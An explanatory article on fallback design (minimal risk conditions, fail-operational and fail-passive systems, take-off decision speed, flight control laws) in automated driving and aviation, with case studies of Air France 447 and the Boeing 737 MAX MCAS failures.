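# Minimal risk conditions and degraded modes: fallbacks in aviation, automated driving and AI agents

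## Three kinds of fallback

A fallback is what a machine does when it can no longer perform its task as designed. Any machine that can hurt people when it fails needs one, whether it is an airliner, a lift or a self-driving car. Engineers have to choose the fallback in advance because a failure leaves little time for thought. In every field, they can have the machine stop, continue with reduced ability, or hand the task to a person.

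The question has recently come up for AI agents as well as vehicles. These agents are AI models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools, software or a robot body. If an agent stops halfway through moving a company's records, some will be in the old system and some in the new, and whoever takes over will have to work out which are which.

Everyday machines use all three fallbacks. If a lift's cable snaps, the lift stops, because the tension in the cable was holding its brakes off the rails in the shaft. A car with an engine fault often keeps going at reduced speed so that the driver can reach a garage. Engineers call this limp-home mode, and *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) uses it as an example of a system that keeps its function with lower performance. Cruise control hands control back to the driver by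 switching itself off and showing a warning. *The safe state*, by the automotive software firm Elektrobit, describes this as the normal safe mode for many driver-assistance systems, but as insufficient once the car does more of the driving itself.

Real designs combine the three kinds of fallback. A self-driving car with a failing sensor may slow down, move to the edge of the road, stop and call someone at a control centre, all within a few minutes.

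### Trains, aircraft and the word "safe"

On a train, compressed air holds the brakes off. If a pipe splits or a carriage comes uncoupled, the pressure falls and the brakes go on without any action by a computer or driver. This is the classic fail-safe design, in which a failure leads to a state that is safe without further control. It works because a stopped train with its brakes on is nearly always out of danger, and because the train can reach that state at almost any moment of the journey. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose usage Stolte and colleagues report, counts a component as fail-safe only for a stated kind of failure in a stated situation. The situation matters because a train stopped in a burning tunnel, for example, is still in danger.

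An aircraft in flight has no such state. If everything is switched off at 10,000 metres, the aircraft starts to come down, and somebody or something still has to fly it to the ground. Aircraft designers therefore require more than a clean shutdown. In a textbook chapter on avionics, Hitt and Mulcare (2001) define a fault-tolerant system as one that provides "continuous, safe operation in the presence of faults". They say such a system must detect the error, assess the damage, recover, and isolate the fault. Aircraft do this largely by carrying spare equipment.

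This predicament also gave rise to the terms "fail-operational" and "fail-passive". A fail-operational system still completes its task, or the critical phase of it, after a specified failure. For example, a fail-operational automatic landing system can lose one of its channels close to the runway and still land the aircraft. A fail-passive system disconnects without a harmful movement and leaves the task to someone else. A fail-passive autopilot leaves the aircraft steady so that the pilot can take over. This requires a pilot who is awake and has enough height to act, because nothing else is flying the aircraft once the autopilot disconnects.

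The computer scientist Hermann Kopetz holds that a safe state is a condition of the thing under control, not of the computer that controls it, a point that Stolte and colleagues take up. An autopilot, for example, can shut down as designed while the aircraft is in trouble. Stolte and colleagues describe a similar case in a car that steers by wire, with two electric motors, A and B, moving the same steering rack. Motor A develops a fault and goes slack, so that it no longer pushes either way. This is a fail-safe response for the motor, but whether it is safe for the car depends on motor B. If B alone can supply all the steering force the car needs, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If B can supply less than the full amount but enough to drive safely, the car is in a degraded mode, which means a defined way of operating with fewer functions or protections after a failure. If B cannot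 steer the car safely, the car is not in a safe state, even though motor A is.

Authors define these terms differently. Stolte and colleagues reviewed the automotive literature and found that some writers call a system fail-operational if it keeps a core function going until the vehicle reaches a defined state, while others require full function. Stolte and colleagues' own taxonomy reserves the term for full performance. Aviation's usual test, whether the aircraft can finish the landing, is looser and perhaps more useful to a passenger.

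### A car can stop, but not anywhere

Road vehicles fall between trains and aircraft because a car can stop within seconds, but it may stop in front of a lorry. In automated driving, the operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as roads, speeds, weather and times of day, for which engineers designed a system. A minimal risk condition (MRC) is the stable, stopped state to which the system or a person brings the vehicle when a trip cannot or should not continue. A minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) is the driving that brings the vehicle to that state. Standards differ on the exact wording of these definitions and on whether a vehicle in an MRC counts as safe.

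According to FAME's *Driving automation fallback* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded dictionary of automated driving, the fallback starts when the vehicle leaves its ODD or when something that the driving depends on fails. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly 30 reasons for a fallback, including flash ice, a dead power supply and passengers who interfere with the driving, and adds a category for events that the designers had never considered.

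The right way to stop depends on what has gone wrong and where the vehicle is. FAME's dictionary entry *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023) gives two examples. A car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault may steer to the hard shoulder, brake gently and put on its hazard lights. A slow urban shuttle whose forward lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance) has broken might halt at once. The shuttle can no longer properly detect what is ahead, and halting is less dangerous when the traffic around it is also slow. The car's sensors still work well enough for it to reach the shoulder, which is safer than stopping in fast traffic.

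The whole idea assumes that less motion means less risk and that the surroundings will adapt to a stationary vehicle. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) spells out this assumption and collects incidents in which the surroundings could not adapt. In Austin, Texas, a driverless car reportedly stopped in the roadway near the scene of a fatal shooting and blocked an emergency medical vehicle until responders steered the car away by hand. Incidents gathered from news reports and public hearings cannot show how common such stops are, but this one shows that a car can do harm without a collision.

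### A way to compare fallbacks

If stopping is not automatically safe, some way of comparing one fallback with another is needed. Simple bookkeeping goes a long way:

**total risk = risk of the manoeuvre + (risk per minute in the end state × minutes until someone resolves it)**

The sum matches how engineers discuss the matter. In *Minimal risk events (MRX) for automated vehicles* (2025), BSI, the British standards body, weighs the risks of the manoeuvre together with those at the stopping place and looks for the combination with the lowest overall risk. The minutes come from a different source. Kröger and Brettin credit Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021), in *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, with the view that a stop is acceptable only if one takes into account how often such stops happen, how risky the position is and how fast someone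 resolves it.

A car that develops a fault in the middle lane of a motorway can stop where it is or limp to the shoulder. The figures and the unit of harm in this example are invented. Standing in the live lane adds 0.001 units of harm a minute, or 0.03 over the 30 minutes that help takes to arrive. Limping to the shoulder adds 0.005 units, because the faulty car must cross a lane, and waiting there adds 0.0001 a minute, or 0.003 over the same 30 minutes. The total is 0.008, so limping to the shoulder does much less harm.

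It does not always win. The shoulder saves 0.027 over half an hour of waiting (0.03 less 0.003), so once the move itself costs more than 0.027 the car does better to stay where it is. A car that can barely steer, or cannot see into the next lane, might well be past that point. The arrival of help matters as much as the state of the car:

| Invented figures | Risk of the move | Risk per minute | Total if help takes 30 minutes | Total if help takes 5 minutes |
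|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in the live lane | 0 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.005 |
| Limp to the shoulder | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 0.008 | 0.0055 |

If help is five minutes away, stopping in the lane is slightly better. The two options are equally good at about five and a half minutes. Two operators could therefore be right to program the same car differently if one has a fast recovery crew and the other a slow one.

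The same sum applies to the other two kinds of fallback. When a car continues to its destination in a degraded mode, the "end state" is the slower driving, and the minutes are those left in the trip. In a handover, the manoeuvre is the transfer itself, including any seconds when neither the machine nor the person has firm control, and the risk afterwards is that of the person driving.

The table assigns no risk to the act of stopping in the lane, although braking in traffic has a risk of its own. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation, by several of the same researchers, in which a remotely driven car lost its connection on an urban road and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied the braking force and the following driver's reaction time, and concluded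 that under their assumptions this fallback could be considered unsafe. The risk per minute is also not really constant, because traffic changes. Kröger and Brettin note that a stop on the shoulder may not stay safe and should end as soon as possible. They also list hazards of the move that a single figure doesn't show. These include a car that swerves into a worse lane, a remote operator whose connection drops halfway, and other drivers who had expected the stationary car to stay where it was.

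The formula covers one event at a time, so it leaves out how often a fallback is used. An over-cautious machine can do more total harm through frequent small stops than a robust one does through rare bad ones. For example, a fallback with a harm of 0.008 per use looks better than one with a harm of 0.03, but a car that uses the first ten times as often accumulates 0.08, compared with 0.03 for a car that uses the second once.

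The risk per minute also depends on whose harm is counted. Stolte and colleagues explain that the main standard for the safety of car electronics defines harm only as injury to people, excluding damage to property. Even under that narrow definition, the risk per minute should include a delay to an ambulance patient, which a car's own sensors cannot measure well.

Even the lowest total risk may be too high. Kröger and Brettin describe a remote operator who must choose between leaving a car in an unacceptable position and moving it at an unacceptable risk. They suggest that the ODD should probably shrink to exclude roads where an emergency stop would leave the car somewhere unacceptable, even if the car can handle driving on them. Brettin and colleagues apply the same reasoning to remote driving, which they would allow only where the vehicle can still bring itself to an adequate stop. If the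 connection fails while a remote operator is guiding a car through roadworks outside its ODD, the operator can no longer steer and the car may have no proper manoeuvre of its own. This reasoning is hard to fault, but applied strictly it could close a good many bridges and tunnels to automated cars.

### When the machine's own picture is wrong

To fill in the figures, the car has to detect whether there is a shoulder, whether it is empty, and whether anything is coming up fast behind. It relies on its sensors and software for this, and these may be what has failed. Brettin and colleagues say that a manoeuvre carried out without analysing the surroundings, which could end in a good place only by luck, cannot be called a minimal risk manoeuvre.

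A train's air brake works without any information about its surroundings. A car needs that information to reach the shoulder, but designers can prepare for losing it. Stolte and colleagues describe a backup called Safe Halt, from the German research project UNICAR*agil*. While the main driving system is working, it plans an emergency path and a maximum speed along it, as well as its normal route. A separate set of sensors monitors the corridor along the emergency path for obstacles. If the main system fails, a selector switches to that path, and Safe Halt controls the speed so that the car stops without hitting any obstacle those sensors have detected.

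This design handles a sudden breakdown well because the emergency path was planned before the fault. It works less well when the main system has been wrong for some time but still reports that it is healthy. In that case, nothing triggers the selector to switch, and the emergency path may be based on the same error. The independent sensors could detect an obstacle on the path, but not that the path leads to the wrong place.

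Asking a person does not fully solve the problem either. Kröger and Brettin point out that a remote operator normally sees the scene through the stranded car's own equipment, so a fault that stops the car from seeing may also limit the operator's view. They write that when the car cannot supply the data, the operator must turn to other sources, such as technical services. Finding them adds to the minutes in the sum.

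## Take-off, automatic landing and flight control laws

In aviation, engineers and regulators decide in advance how the pilots or autopilot will respond to a given failure, and the speed or height at which that response changes. The simplest case is the take-off run, where an aircraft can stop if the failure comes early, but a heavy one near the end no longer has enough runway.

### Take-off decision speed

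Before each take-off the crew obtains a speed called V1, which depends on the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather. If an engine fails early enough for the pilots to begin braking by V1, they stop. If it fails later, they normally continue, because stopping would be more dangerous. They then climb on the remaining power and come back to land.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines V1 in two ways in its *Pilot Guide to Takeoff Safety*. It is the highest speed at which the crew can begin to stop and still stay on the runway, and the lowest speed from which the aircraft can continue with a failed engine and be 35 feet (about 11 metres) up by the runway's end. A lightly loaded aircraft on a long runway has a range of speeds at which it could either stop or continue. Extra weight narrows this range from both ends, and at the maximum weight for that runway only one speed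 is left.

Some simple arithmetic shows how sharp the limit is. An aircraft travelling at 75 m/s (270 km/h) and braking at a steady 3 m/s² needs this much runway:

**75² ÷ (2 × 3) ≈ 938 m**

If only 800 m remain, it leaves the end at this speed:

**√(75² − 2 × 3 × 800) = √825 ≈ 29 m/s**

That is just over 100 km/h. The runway is only 15% too short, but the aircraft still has 38% of its speed when it reaches the end of the runway. Steady braking removes the same energy in every metre, and energy depends on the square of speed, so most of the slowing happens at the end.

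Braking late has a similar effect. Suppose the remaining 938 m is exactly enough to stop, but the pilot starts braking one second late, while the engines are still adding 2 m/s every second. In that second the aircraft travels 76 m and reaches 77 m/s, so it runs off the end at about 28 m/s.

The FAA considers the common name "decision speed" misleading, because V1 is the last moment for the first action to stop the aircraft, so the pilot must already have decided by then. The certified stopping distance is based on an engine failure at least one second before V1. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 25.109* (2024) also adds the distance that the aircraft covers in two seconds at V1, which would be 150 m in the example. According to the FAA, such allowances give an average pilot time to apply the brakes, close the throttles and raise the speedbrakes (panels on the wings), not extra time to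 decide.

Stopping after V1 does not always end in an overrun. In June 2024, a first officer at London Gatwick heard the automatic "V1" call and pulled the thrust levers back instead of moving his hand to the control column. The aircraft stopped with about 700 m of runway left and had a brake fire, according to the account Masson quotes in *Any rejected takeoff from above V1 is a potential overrun (SKYbrary article)*. The FAA still tells pilots to treat V1 as a limit, however much runway seems to remain, because few airlines give crews the figures for the true last stopping point. The only exception is when the pilot has reason to think the aircraft is unsafe or unable to fly.

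Pilots have often rejected take-offs they should have continued. The FAA guide counts 97 accidents and serious incidents up to the end of 2003 in which a Western-built jet overran the runway after a rejected take-off, out of about 430 million take-offs. The 57 accidents among them killed more than 400 people. In 55% of the 97 events the crew began to stop after V1, and in more than three-quarters the engines were giving full power. One crew rejected the take-off because the copilot's side window came open four knots above V1, and the aircraft hit a blast fence and caught fire.

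An industry training programme in 1993 aimed to reduce accidents after rejected take-offs. van Es (2010), in *Rejecting a takeoff after V1…why does it (still) happen?*, compared 135 accidents and serious incidents from before and after the programme in which the crew began to stop above V1. The aircraft could not stop on the runway in 90% of them. This overstates the share for all such stops, because the sample excludes those that ended without serious trouble. The accident rate fell by about 25% after 1993, though better engines and tyres may explain some of the fall. With hindsight, 51% of the decisions to stop were wrong before the programme and 44% after it.

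Van Es's explanation is convincing. The exception to the rule is much harder to use than the rule itself. After an engine failure, the crew has instruments to read and a rule to apply, but after a loud bang and heavy vibration, they must judge whether the aircraft is "unsafe to fly", a term nobody has defined for them.

Designers and airlines have responded by giving crews fewer decisions to make. Many airlines tell pilots to stop for any warning up to about 80 or 100 knots, but only for serious problems between that speed and V1. Most modern aircraft also suppress some system warnings from about 80 knots until the aircraft is 1,500 feet up, so that crews don't make a dangerous stop because of a minor fault.

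### Landing in fog

An aircraft on its final approach cannot stop, but it can usually climb away and try again, a manoeuvre called a go-around. In thick fog the pilots may see the runway only in the last seconds, if at all, and an automatic landing system lands the aircraft. Its designers have to decide what should happen if part of the system fails during the descent.

Two current documents cover the most demanding landings, known as Category III. *CS-AWO Issue 2* (2022), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), specifies the equipment. The FAA's *Criteria for Approval/Authorization of All Weather Operations* (2018) guides US airlines that want permission to fly these approaches. Both documents classify landing systems as fail-passive or fail-operational.

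A typical fail-passive system has two autopilots that check each other. When they disagree, the system detects a fault but can't identify which autopilot is wrong, so it leaves the landing to the pilot. A fail-operational system may have three autopilots, so that two can still check each other if one fails, or it may have two autopilots, each with its own monitor.

How much the pilots must be able to see depends on whether the landing system is fail-passive or fail-operational. A fail-passive approach has a decision height, usually at least 50 feet (15 metres) above the runway, by which the pilot must see enough to land or else go around. If the autopilot then fails at 30 feet, the pilot can finish the landing by hand or climb away. Some light aircraft can now land themselves after the pilot has collapsed, but if a fail-passive system failed during such a landing, nobody could take over.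 A fail-operational airliner can have a lower decision height or none. The FAA lets US airlines land with fail-operational systems when visibility along the runway is as low as 300 feet (about 90 metres).

Fail-operational approaches also use a second height, the alert height. If one of the required redundant systems fails above it, the crew abandons the approach and goes around. If the same failure happens below it, the crew ignores it and the remaining equipment lands the aircraft. EASA requires an alert height of at least 100 feet and says it should not normally exceed 300 feet. The FAA allows airlines to set it at 200 feet or lower.

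| | Fail-passive system | Fail-operational system |
|---|---|---|
| One failure high on the approach | Go around, or continue only if the crew can use a higher decision height | The same, for any failure above the alert height |
| One failure close to the ground | The pilot takes over and goes around or lands by hand | Below the alert height, the remaining equipment completes the landing |
| How often the automatic landing may be lost near the ground | At most once in 1,000 approaches, below the decision height | "Extremely remote", below the alert height |

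Under FAA guidance, a crew that loses one autopilot of a fail-operational system after the approach has begun should go around. The remaining system works much like a fail-passive one, but the crew may not switch to the higher decision height of 50 feet at that stage. Changing the plan in the last minutes of an approach in fog adds work and makes errors more likely.

The same fault matters at 250 feet and not at 150 mostly because so little time is left before landing. An airliner on a normal approach descends at about 3.5 metres a second, so it needs roughly 17 seconds to come down from 200 feet. Suppose, for illustration, that the remaining equipment fails once in 10,000 hours. The chance that it fails in those 17 seconds is about 1 in 2 million, compared with about 1 in 60,000 over ten minutes. A go-around also becomes less attractive near the ground, because the aircraft sinks a little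 further before it climbs and its wheels may touch the runway.

The alert height is a less strict limit than V1, because an aircraft below the alert height can still climb away, while a heavy aircraft past V1 may have no room to stop. EASA requires that a go-around be possible from any point down to touchdown, without exceptional skill, alertness or strength. A pilot who sees that the aircraft will miss the landing zone can and should go around. The alert height rule only prevents a single failure in a redundant component from triggering a go-around.

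Below the alert height, EASA allows a fail-operational system to withhold a failure warning if the automatic landing can continue and the crew does not need to act on the fault. The information must be available to the crew and mechanics afterwards. The same reasoning applies during the take-off run, though it goes against the usual instinct that an operator should be told everything immediately.

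### One in a billion

Fail-operational landing and flight controls both depend on spare equipment, and regulators need to decide how much is enough. The FAA's 2024 guidance on system safety, *AC 25.1309-1B*, sorts failures by their effects and sets a maximum probability for each class. A catastrophic failure condition, which would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, must be "extremely improbable", meaning about one in a billion per flight hour or less. The term "extremely remote", used in the landing rules, means between one in 10 million and one in a billion on the same scale.

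The target applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the usual derivation starts from an aim of less than one accident in 10 million hours for all systems together. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each may contribute a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion hours.

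Nobody can confirm such a number by flying. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years to accumulate a billion hours. Manufacturers therefore have to calculate it, and the result depends heavily on whether the backup components fail independently.

Take a system with two channels, either of which can do the job alone, and let each fail once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both in the same hour is:

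**1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 100 million**

Now suppose that 1% of failures hit both channels, perhaps because the channels share a power supply. Those failures alone occur at this rate:

**1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1 in a million**

The shared failures are a hundred times as frequent as the coincidences, so the coincidences hardly matter any more. Adding a third channel does not help if the shared cause hits that one too:

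| Each channel fails once in 10,000 hours | Chance per hour of losing every channel |
|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two independent channels | 1 in 100 million |
| Three independent channels | 1 in a trillion |
| Two channels, 1% of failures shared | About 1 in a million |
| Three channels, 1% of failures shared by all | About 1 in a million |

To reach one in a billion with three such channels, the designers would have to ensure that no more than about one failure in 100,000 was shared by all of them. It is hard to see how anyone could measure a fraction that small. The FAA avoids relying on it by also requiring that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely. Under the guidance, multiple failures count as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. In a system with two channels, if losing both would bring the aircraft down, a shared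 power supply would break this rule no matter how rarely it failed.

The guidance lists many ways that separate equipment can fail together, including fire, leaking fluid, excessive voltage, a sensor that feeds several systems, and mistakes in design or maintenance. Distance and barriers protect against fire. Manufacturers can guard against design mistakes by building the channels differently. The Airbus A320, for example, has two types of computer for its main flight controls, with different processors and separately written software, so one programming error should not stop both types. But separately built channels may still share a fault if their teams correctly follow the same wrong specification.

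The figure of 1 in 100 million also assumes that both channels are working at the start of the hour. If one of them is a standby that mechanics check every 100 flight hours, and nothing reveals a fault between checks, there is on average a 0.5% chance that the standby has already failed when the main channel fails. The chance of losing both then rises fiftyfold, to about 1 in 2 million per hour, although neither channel has become less reliable. The FAA calls such a hidden fault latent and expects manufacturers to account for how long it can go unnoticed.

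### Normal, alternate and direct law

On Airbus fly-by-wire airliners, the pilot's sidestick sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. The computers turn stick movements into surface movements according to rules called control laws. Enough failures can leave the controls working but the computers without something they need to fly the aircraft as designed. The controls then step down through a series of degraded modes. The details differ between models, and what follows describes the A320.

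In **normal law**, moving the stick forwards or back commands a vertical acceleration, and moving it sideways commands a rate of roll. The computers work out how far to move the control surfaces and keep the aircraft in trim. They also enforce limits, called protections, that stop the pilot from banking beyond 67 degrees, raising the nose above about 30 degrees or overloading the structure. If the pilot pulls the stick fully back, the computers hold the aircraft just short of a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. Normal law remains available after any single failure, so by aviation's usual test the flight controls are fail-operational at this level.

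**Alternate law** takes over after certain combinations of failures, such as the loss of two of the three units that supply air data or two of the three that sense the aircraft's motion. Forward and backward movements of the stick work as in normal law, and the computers still protect the structure against overload. Sideways movements act directly on the control surfaces, and the limits on bank and nose angle no longer apply. The aircraft can now stall, because it loses normal law's firm protection against stalling. The computers instead lower the nose gently as the aircraft gets slow, but the pilot can override them, and some failures remove this help too. A warning still sounds near the stall.

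The protections rely on measurements of speed and of the angle at which the wings meet the air. If the flight computers lose reliable measurements, a protection might push the nose down even though the pilot is flying correctly. Airbus therefore removes protections in that case and leaves the decision to the pilot.

In **direct law**, the surfaces move in proportion to the stick, much as in an older airliner. All the protections are gone, and the pilot must trim the aircraft with a hand wheel. Losing all three motion-sensing units can cause this. An A320 in alternate law also switches to direct law when the crew lowers the landing gear, so the change comes shortly before landing, without a new failure that would alert the crew. The next level down is a mechanical backup, in which the pilots use the trim wheel and rudder pedals to keep the aircraft under control while they try to restore the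 computers or the power.

| | What the crew sees | Protection against a stall |
|---|---|---|
| Normal law | Green marks at the bank and nose-angle limits on the main flight display | The computers prevent it |
| Alternate law | A chime, the message "ALTN LAW" with "PROT LOST", and amber crosses in place of the green marks | Warning, and in some cases a nose-down push that the pilot can override |
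| Direct law | The message "DIRECT LAW" and an amber instruction to use manual trim | Warning only |

The difficulty lies in the change between modes, since none of them is especially hard to fly and pilots flew airliners without such protections for decades. In normal law, pulling the stick fully back is a reasonable way to escape danger near the ground, but in alternate law it can stall the aircraft. The crew must notice a few words and some small amber crosses, probably while dealing with several other warnings, and then give up a habit. The crew of Air France 447, who were unprepared for alternate law, failed to do this in 2009.

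### What each extra mode costs

Every fallback has to be designed, along with the transitions into it. With three control laws there are three possible steps down: normal to alternate, normal to direct, and alternate to direct. Counting the mechanical backup as a fourth mode doubles the number to six. Each step has to be safe whenever it might occur, including in a turn or a few metres above the runway. A faulty fallback can also create a hazard while the primary system is working. Some landing systems have a head-up display to guide the pilot if the autopilot fails, and EASA requires that a fault in the display should not lead the pilot to disconnect a working autopilot and follow the faulty guidance.

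More modes require more testing. For Category III landings, EASA expects manufacturers to show the effects of failures in the landing system, the engines, the nose-wheel steering and the radio equipment on the ground. They may do most of this in a simulator but must confirm some cases in flight. They typically fly about ten go-arounds to show that going around close to the ground is safe. EASA also requires the cockpit to let the pilot readily tell, at the alert height, what the system can still do.

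Training is probably the hardest part to keep up, because reliable aircraft give pilots so little practice. The FAA guide estimates that one take-off in 3,000 is rejected. A long-haul pilot who makes eight departures a month would face one about every 30 years, mostly at low speed. Pilots therefore have to get nearly all their experience of the dangerous cases in a simulator, and somebody must choose which failures they practise there. After the crew of a Boeing 737 rejected a take-off above V1 at Eindhoven in 2010, Dutch investigators found that training concentrated on engine failures, although these account for fewer than a quarter of rejected take-offs (SKYbrary, *B738, Eindhoven Netherlands, 2010*).

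## Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX 8s crashed minutes after take-off, one in Indonesia and one in Ethiopia, killing all 346 people on board the two aircraft. Each of the three accidents began with false readings from small external sensors, while the engines and control surfaces still worked. The manufacturers and regulators had considered such failures and had counted on the pilots to deal with them.

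### Air France 447

The A330 measures its airspeed with three Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that register the pressure of the oncoming air. The aircraft was flying at 35,000 feet through the top of a cloud layer near the equator, and ice crystals probably blocked the probes faster than their heaters could clear them. Having three probes gave no protection because they all passed through the same ice. Such a blockage usually lasts a minute or two.

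The BEA, France's air accident investigation authority, reconstructed the flight from two recorders that a search team raised from the seabed 23 months after the crash. Its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) gives the times to the second. The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes before the trouble started, and the less experienced of the two copilots was flying from the right-hand seat.

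| Seconds after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The autopilot disconnects, followed by the automatic thrust control. The flight controls change from normal to alternate law, which no longer prevents a stall. The copilot on the right takes over and pulls the nose up. |
| 5 | The stall warning sounds briefly, twice. |
| 11 | The other copilot says "we've lost the speeds" and then mentions alternate law. |
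| 31 | The speed on the left-hand display is correct again. The aircraft has lost about 50 knots and is still climbing. |
| 46 | The stall warning starts again and continues for 54 seconds. The pilot selects full thrust and keeps pulling the nose up. |
| About 60 | All three displayed speeds agree again, at 185 knots. The aircraft soon peaks at about 38,000 feet. |
| 97 | The captain returns. Seconds later the stall warning stops, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. |
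| About 130 | The pilot lowers the nose and the stall warning returns. |
| 252 | The ground proximity warning sounds. |
| 263 | The aircraft hits the sea. |

The crew had 46 seconds between the first alarm and the continuous stall warning, and they needed to do very little in that time. In a simulation for the investigation, the aircraft rolled slowly to the left if nobody touched the controls, but its nose angle and altitude hardly changed. The procedure for unreliable airspeed is also short. A crew switches off the remaining automatic systems, sets a nose angle (5 degrees at that altitude) and thrust known to be safe, and only then works out which readings are wrong.

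Instead the pilot raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute. Its engines could not sustain such a climb in thin air, so it gained height by losing speed. The size of the loss is easy to estimate. At 237 m/s, roughly the aircraft's cruising speed, a climb of 3,000 feet (914 metres) without any extra push from the engines leaves:

**√(237² − 2 × 9.8 × 914) ≈ 196 m/s**

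That is a loss of 17% before counting the extra drag, which grows as the wings meet the air at a steeper angle. At first, the engines were also producing less thrust than level flight required. In cruise, the wings' angle to the air is only about 1.5 degrees below the one that triggers the stall warning, so there was little margin for any of this.

The BEA could explain the pilot's first pull on the stick better than his later ones. It was dark and turbulent, the alarm was a shock, and the aircraft had begun to roll. The blocked probes also made his altimeter read about 330 feet too low, so he may have been trying to regain height he had not lost. The BEA lists several possible reasons for the later nose-up inputs, including his preoccupation with the roll and his earlier wish to climb out of the cloud, but does not choose between them.

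The cockpit displays and alerts were of little help to the crew. The flight computers had changed to alternate law because they had detected a sudden drop in the measured speeds, but no message showed this cause. The screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and of the protections. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. The flight director, a pair of bars on the main display that shows the pilot where to point the nose, disappeared and came back several times. Unlike a disconnected autopilot, which stays off until a pilot presses a button, the bars return by themselves once two speeds agree. When they returned on this flight, they mostly indicated a climb, and the pilot may have followed them into the stall.

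The stall warning also had a flaw. It relies on sensors that measure the angle at which air meets the aircraft, and these need a reasonable airflow to work. If all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle as invalid and silence the warning. This prevents false alarms, and an airliner in flight should never be that slow. But Air France 447 was falling so steeply that the air met it at more than 40 degrees, and the Pitot probes, which no longer faced into the flow, registered less than 60 knots. The warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back. At least twice, he then raised the nose and the warning stopped again.

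The interruptions in the stall warning probably did not cause the crash. The warning had already sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot had mentioned it. The BEA thinks the aircraft was almost certainly past recovery by the time the warning became intermittent. But the interruptions made the situation much harder to understand for the captain, who had missed the first minute and a half.

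Neither copilot seems to have realised that the aircraft had stalled. At one point the pilot flying reduced the thrust to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes, perhaps because he thought the aircraft was going too fast. He may also have believed that an Airbus could not stall, which is nearly true in normal law.

### Other crews who lost their airspeed

Most crews who met the same failure had much less trouble. The BEA studied 13 earlier cases on the A330 and its sister model, the A340, in which the airspeed readings became unreliable in cruise. The autopilot disconnected every time, but all 13 crews got it back. In 12 cases the aircraft stayed in alternate law for the rest of the flight. The longest continuous loss of speed readings lasted 3 minutes 20 seconds, much longer than on Air France 447. Even so, apart from five deliberate descents, the aircraft stayed within about 1,000 feet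 of their cruising altitude.

A 2003 flight by the Brazilian airline TAM, which the investigators considered separately, came closer to disaster. When the autopilot disconnected, both pilots pulled the nose up, one of them as far as the stick would go, and the stall warning sounded several times. They responded by pushing the nose down hard, and the aircraft stayed within 600 feet of its original altitude.

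These cases cannot show how often the failure ends badly, because the investigators knew of others but lacked the data to study them. They do show that Air France 447 was not the typical outcome. As far as the recordings and the pilots' accounts reveal, none of the 13 crews carried out the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and four did not identify the problem correctly. The stall warning sounded in nine cases, and many pilots in such incidents took it for a false alarm. The crews stayed safe mostly through ordinary flying. They held the nose near its usual angle or descended a little, and waited.

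*The ironies of human factors (2025)* argues that engineers tend to treat the variability of human performance as a liability, although few of their own safety measures would work without it. These flights fit that argument well. The 13 crews improvised successfully, but because they succeeded, nobody noticed that crews were not using the procedure. Airbus, the airlines and the authorities knew about the incidents, but they believed the procedure kept the risk under control and concentrated on the probes instead. Air France had decided to fit a new probe model and finished the first aircraft on 30 May 2009, two days before the accident.

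### The 737 MAX and MCAS

The 737 MAX's engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and mounted further forward, and they tend to push the nose up when the wings meet the air at a steep angle. Boeing wanted the aircraft to handle like its predecessors, so it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated a steep angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two of these angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time, without comparing their readings.

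On Lion Air flight 610, the sensor in use read about 20 degrees too high. The *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency, traces the fault to a replacement sensor that was already defective when it was installed. The false reading caused MCAS to push the nose down on an aircraft that was flying normally. The pilots could move the tail back with a switch on the control wheel, but MCAS started again about five seconds after they released it. The captain countered it more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The aircraft hit the sea about 13 minutes after take-off, and all 189 people on board died.

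Boeing rated a mistaken activation of MCAS as "major", two classes below catastrophic, because it assumed that the pilots would recognise the movement and correct it promptly. The US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* puts the assumed time at four seconds, in line with federal guidance. It also describes a simulator session in 2012 in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result catastrophic.

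Reaction time matters because MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer steadily, by up to 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds. A pilot who responds after four seconds has about 1.1 degrees to undo, while one who takes ten seconds has the full 2.5. If the slower pilot undoes only part of that before MCAS starts again, the next movement adds to what is left.

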